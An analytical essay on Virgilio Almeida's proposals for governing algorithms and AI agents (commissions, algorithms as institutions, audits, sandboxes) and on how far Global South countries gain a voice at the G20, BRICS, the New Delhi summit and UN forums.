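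The best argument against building a national model from scratch is that Brazil could adapt a strong open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. Chinese and other developers give such models away, so Brazil could spend much of the R$1.1 billion planned for Portuguese data and models on something else. It could keep using a model it had downloaded even if the developer stopped publishing new versions. Brazilian companies had also built language models in Portuguese before the plan existed, including NeuralMind's BERTimbau.

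Using a free model still takes expertise. Somebody has to choose the model, test it on Brazilian questions and correct faults such as the American bias that Mor-Lan and colleagues found. Running it for millions of people also takes a lot of computing power, and Santos said that 60% of the processing for Brazilian AI takes place abroad.

The academy's group wrote mainly about universities, and the largest gap in its proposals may be the training of government officials. According to the Senado Federal, Brazil has strong AI researchers but few civil servants with specialist knowledge of AI, and the government had no permanent national programme to train the officials who would audit and supervise AI systems. Even if academics understand why a foreign system is unsuitable, the officials who sign the contracts need to understand it too.

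## Which institutions does he want, and where would poorer countries have a say?

Almeida's first proposal for governing algorithms, made with Danilo Doneda in 2016, was for a multistakeholder commission in each country to set rules in advance for algorithms to follow. As he later described it to Pesquisa FAPESP, the plan looks like CGI.br applied to algorithms instead of the internet. A poorer country could have set up such a commission without waiting for a treaty, but the commission would have given it a say only within its own borders.

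He and Doneda were interested both in governance by algorithms, which can decide who gets a loan or what a taxi ride costs, and in governance of algorithms, in which people find out how the software works and set limits on it. Almeida illustrated the difficulty of finding out how the software works with COMPAS, a program that several American courts use in parole decisions. He said neither the judges nor the government knew its criteria, because its makers treated them as a trade secret.

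When the interviewer asked whether the idea had worked, Almeida said no, "because the problem remains." Companies still did not disclose how their algorithms worked. He named no country that had tried a commission, so we learn little from his answer about how one would perform, but the secrecy is a serious obstacle. Anyone can read the internet's technical standards, while a commission on algorithms would have to supervise secret software that changes as it learns from new data. If American judges cannot see inside a program that their own courts use, a commission in a small African country is unlikely to do better with a foreign platform.

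### Algorithms as institutions

Almeida then developed his ideas with political scientists, writing *Governance for the Digital World* with Fernando Filgueiras and *Algorithmic Institutionalism* with Filgueiras and Ricardo Fabrino Mendonça. In the second book and related essays, the three treat an algorithm as an institution, like a law or a custom, because it sets rules that structure how people interact. Their *Thinking of Algorithms as Institutions* gives the example of recommendation systems, which connect people's preferences to their choices and so determine what they pay attention to.

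In slides for a lecture, Almeida (2023) discussed an algorithm that gives each patient a score, which determines who lives and who dies. A computer scientist might ask how many decimal places the score should have. This is also a moral question, because an extra decimal place can put one patient ahead of another whose need is practically the same. Almeida concluded that technology experts should not settle such questions alone.

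If an algorithm is an institution rather than only a product, the people who live under its rules can claim a part in making them, as they can with a law. Poorer countries could then do more than look for another supplier when they are dissatisfied. This application to poorer countries is an inference, and it does not settle whether Brazilians, Americans or all of a recommendation system's users should decide how it works. A law has a defined public, the citizens of the country that passed it, but a recommendation system may have users in nearly every country.

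### Agents, audits and sandboxes

His latest proposal concerns AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for people without their approval at each step. Almeida, Filgueiras and Mendonça (2026), in *Governing AI Agents with Democratic 'Algorithmic Institutions'*, argue that an agent is both an institution and an actor. An agent that buys supplies for a hospital, for instance, might set the terms on which companies can bid and then choose the winner.

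Agents also act faster than people can review their decisions, and when several interact, it is hard to tell who is responsible for the result. The usual answer is more software, such as systems that register, license and monitor agents. Almeida and his co-authors accept automated monitoring as part of the solution, but they worry that each new layer of software leaves people less room to make decisions.

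They therefore want people to define and record each agent's goals, so that somebody can trace responsibility to a person. They also want people to lead the audits and companies to monitor and control what their agents do. These demands are sensible, but a record of the goal shows only what someone asked for, so auditors would also need a record of what the agent did. If agents act at machine speed, human auditors cannot examine every decision. They would have to take samples or let software pick out the suspicious cases, which would bring back some of the dependence on software that the essay warns about.

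For the wider system, Almeida and colleagues recommend polycentric governance, in which many independent centres make decisions with no single authority above them. One method is the sandbox, a controlled setting for trying out a system within agreed limits. Their example is GovAI, a platform where Australian public servants develop and test AI tools for their own work. They would combine local experiments like this with national laws, professional standards and rules for particular fields.

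The argument's weakness is that they also describe today's AI governance as polycentric, and as a weak patchwork without a centre, so more centres cannot be the whole remedy. They want to add people with real authority in each centre, but they do not explain what the other centres should do when a company ignores one of them.

The essay does not discuss the Global South, and its example is Australia, a rich country with plenty of trained officials. The example also concerns how a government uses AI, which is only part of the problem. A ministry that tests a model in a sandbox might find that it gives answers suited to the United States when asked about Brazil. The ministry could then refuse to use the model but could not make the developer retrain it.

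### Has he given up on big conferences?

Almeida and colleagues want people to take part directly in designing and building solutions, "more than large multi-stakeholder councils". The phrase could mean that direct participation should replace councils or only that councils are not enough. On either reading, the proposal differs considerably from NETmundial, where well over a thousand people worked towards a single text.

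It is much closer to CGI.br and to the 2016 proposal, which already had a separate centre in each country. He told NETmundial+10 that the 2014 principles needed practices, and local sandboxes could also be practices of that kind. He has probably extended the multistakeholder model by moving participation from negotiating principles to designing actual systems.

The change has an advantage for weaker participants, because local projects have no single text that powerful governments can rewrite at the last minute, as Kovacs thought they had done at NETmundial. But local projects do not produce a common position that poorer countries can take to a negotiation, and a large supplier could dominate a small project with far fewer people watching.

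### His statements on the G20, BRICS and the UN

Almeida has said little about the international forums that discuss AI. His clearest statement is *IA, sustentabilidade e COP30*, a column in the newspaper Valor Econômico. In it, Gaetani and Almeida (2024) wrote that Brazil could use the G20, which it was chairing, and COP30, the UN climate conference it would host in 2025, to propose governance frameworks for both AI and climate change. They also noted that Brazil was about to chair the enlarged BRICS group of emerging economies, but proposed nothing specific for it.

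They compared safeguards for AI to those for natural resources, which set a measurable limit on the harm users may cause. Such a limit would suit the electricity and water that data centres consume, one of their main worries. It would be harder to apply to discrimination or the loss of privacy, where people disagree about what to measure.

The column is about Brazil's opportunity and offers no plan for giving a say to countries that do not chair or host such meetings. It is also partly an insider's view, because Francisco Gaetani, an economist, was then a secretary in the federal government's management ministry.

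Almeida took part in the G20's discussions himself, representing the S20, the group of science academies from G20 countries, at a seminar in Brasília in April 2024. The seminar's programme, the G20's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence for Social Equity and Sustainable Development* (2024), lists him as the keynote speaker on "Challenges for AI sovereignty" but gives only the title of his talk. No statement by him on the AI summits or the UN's new AI bodies was found, but one may well exist, since he has written newspaper columns for many years.

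### What Brazil got from the G20

Brazil made AI and inequality a priority of its G20 year. The organisers' summary of the Brasília seminar, the G20 Digital Economy Working Group's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence for Social Equity and Sustainable Development*, lists four priorities for developing countries: trained people, data policies, investment in computing, and platform regulation. The list resembles the academy report that Almeida coordinated, but it cannot be credited to him because the organisers did not record who proposed it. The organisers also wanted countries' regulations to work together in a way that was "emancipatory and not colonizing".

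In September 2024, the G20's digital economy ministers met in Maceió and discussed AI for inclusive development and the reduction of inequality. But getting a subject onto the agenda is easier than changing what governments do about it. Data Privacy Brasil, a research organisation that helped to lead a task force of think tanks during the Brazilian presidency, reviewed the results in *Agenda-setting and networked influence in digital policy*. It concluded that the task force succeeded less by influencing the leaders' declaration than by shaping debates elsewhere, including under South Africa's presidency in 2025. The organisation was judging its own work, so its claim of wider influence needs some caution, but it had little reason to understate its effect on the declaration.

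Most poorer countries are not members of the G20 in their own right, although the African Union joined in 2023. In a policy brief, the think tanks New America and the Igarapé Institute asked the G20 to negotiate a statement on AI governance that reflected the priorities of its Global South members, according to the institute's *New Brief Urges G20 to Bridge the Growing AI Governance Divide*. Even if the G20 did so, countries such as Mozambique or Bolivia would depend on others to represent them there.

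### New Delhi

In February 2026, India hosted the first global AI summit held in the Global South. Many campaigners hoped that it would put the priorities of poorer countries first. Data Privacy Brasil concluded in *Global AI Governance* that the summit had largely repeated the pattern of earlier ones, with a non-binding final declaration. The declaration did not acknowledge the results of the summit's own working groups, one of which Brazil and Japan had led together. Civil society groups had no formal way to influence the text. Companies had a more prominent place, and Google and Microsoft used the occasion to showcase investments of $15 billion and $17.5 billion in AI infrastructure.

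Data Privacy Brasil reported in *From Participation to Agenda-Setting* that some groups were afraid to complain because an open letter might harm their visa applications. It also quoted a civil society leader who said there was no point in being in the living-room photograph if others made the important decisions in the kitchen.

The criticism of the process is persuasive, but the broader disappointment is more open to question, because a Global South country set the agenda in New Delhi. Prime Minister Narendra Modi wanted investment and economic growth, and the summit served those aims. President Lula, by contrast, spoke about autonomous weapons, disinformation and violence against women, and called for the UN to be the main centre of AI governance. India and Brazil had also disagreed at NETmundial in 2014. A seat for one large developing country does not give the others a voice, and it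 may give that country an advantage over them in competing for investment.

Data Privacy Brasil wants the organisers of the next summit, in Switzerland in 2027, to learn from internet governance. It recommends that they consult openly while the agenda is still undecided, record which contributions they accepted or rejected and why, and record dissent. The emphasis on records comes from NETmundial+10, and keeping them would answer Russia's complaint about the drafting at the original NETmundial conference. Records would make it easier to see who had lost an argument and how, but they would not give small countries more power over the outcome.

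### A seat at the UN

The UN comes closer to including everyone than the G20 or the summits do. Its members agreed on a Global Digital Compact in 2024, which led to an independent scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The organisers scheduled the first Dialogue for 6–7 July 2026 in Geneva. The panel assesses evidence and the Dialogue is for discussion, so neither can impose rules on companies or governments.

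Brazil supports the UN's role, and the BRICS countries endorsed it in a declaration on AI during Brazil's presidency in 2025. Data Privacy Brasil points out that the United States opposes a global framework for AI governance within the UN. Even where countries are equal members, some may be less able to take part in the work. Data Privacy Brasil reports that civil society groups and participants from the Global South struggled with short deadlines and limited access to preparatory documents during the negotiations on the Compact. A foreign ministry with two people covering all of technology would have the same trouble.

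### The problem of leverage

With local institutions of the kind Almeida proposes, a poorer country can test an AI system, refuse to buy it or restrict how its own officials use it. But it gains much less influence over the companies and governments that build the strongest models. A company that earns little in a country may find it cheaper to leave or ignore the regulator than to obey a rule. Countries also compete for investment. India offered tax incentives for data centres, and a neighbour that imposed strict conditions might lose the business.

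Some of the harm also begins abroad. The dangers Almeida and colleagues describe include AI-enabled cyberattacks and coordinated agents that manipulate public debate online. A sandbox in Mozambique would not stop an attacker in another country from using a model built in a third.

The best reply is that independent centres can work together. Almeida and his co-authors want a network of them, with collaborative norms alongside national laws. They do not explain how poorer countries could use such a network, but without needing permission from the United States or China, these countries could agree on common tests and common conditions for public contracts. A company whose product failed the tests would then lose the business of several governments at once. Brazil could share its results with Angola and Mozambique, which also use Portuguese and have fewer researchers to do the testing.

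Not every centre needs the power to compel companies. If one centre makes them disclose information, the others can use it too, as with the European figures on moderators.

Almeida told Pesquisa FAPESP that crises often prompt action. Besides the Snowden affair, he cited the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a British company collected the data of up to 87 million Facebook users. Brazil's data protection law followed the scandal. A country that has already worked out its rules will have something to propose when the next crisis comes, as Brazil had the Marco Civil in 2013.

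This kind of cooperation would work best for products that companies want to sell to governments. It would have much less effect on how developers train their most powerful models, or on attacks from abroad. Addressing those problems requires agreement from the countries where the developers are based, and Almeida and his co-authors do not explain how local centres would obtain it. The centres could give diplomats from poorer countries better evidence to take to the UN, but the diplomats would still have to persuade the US and Chinese governments.
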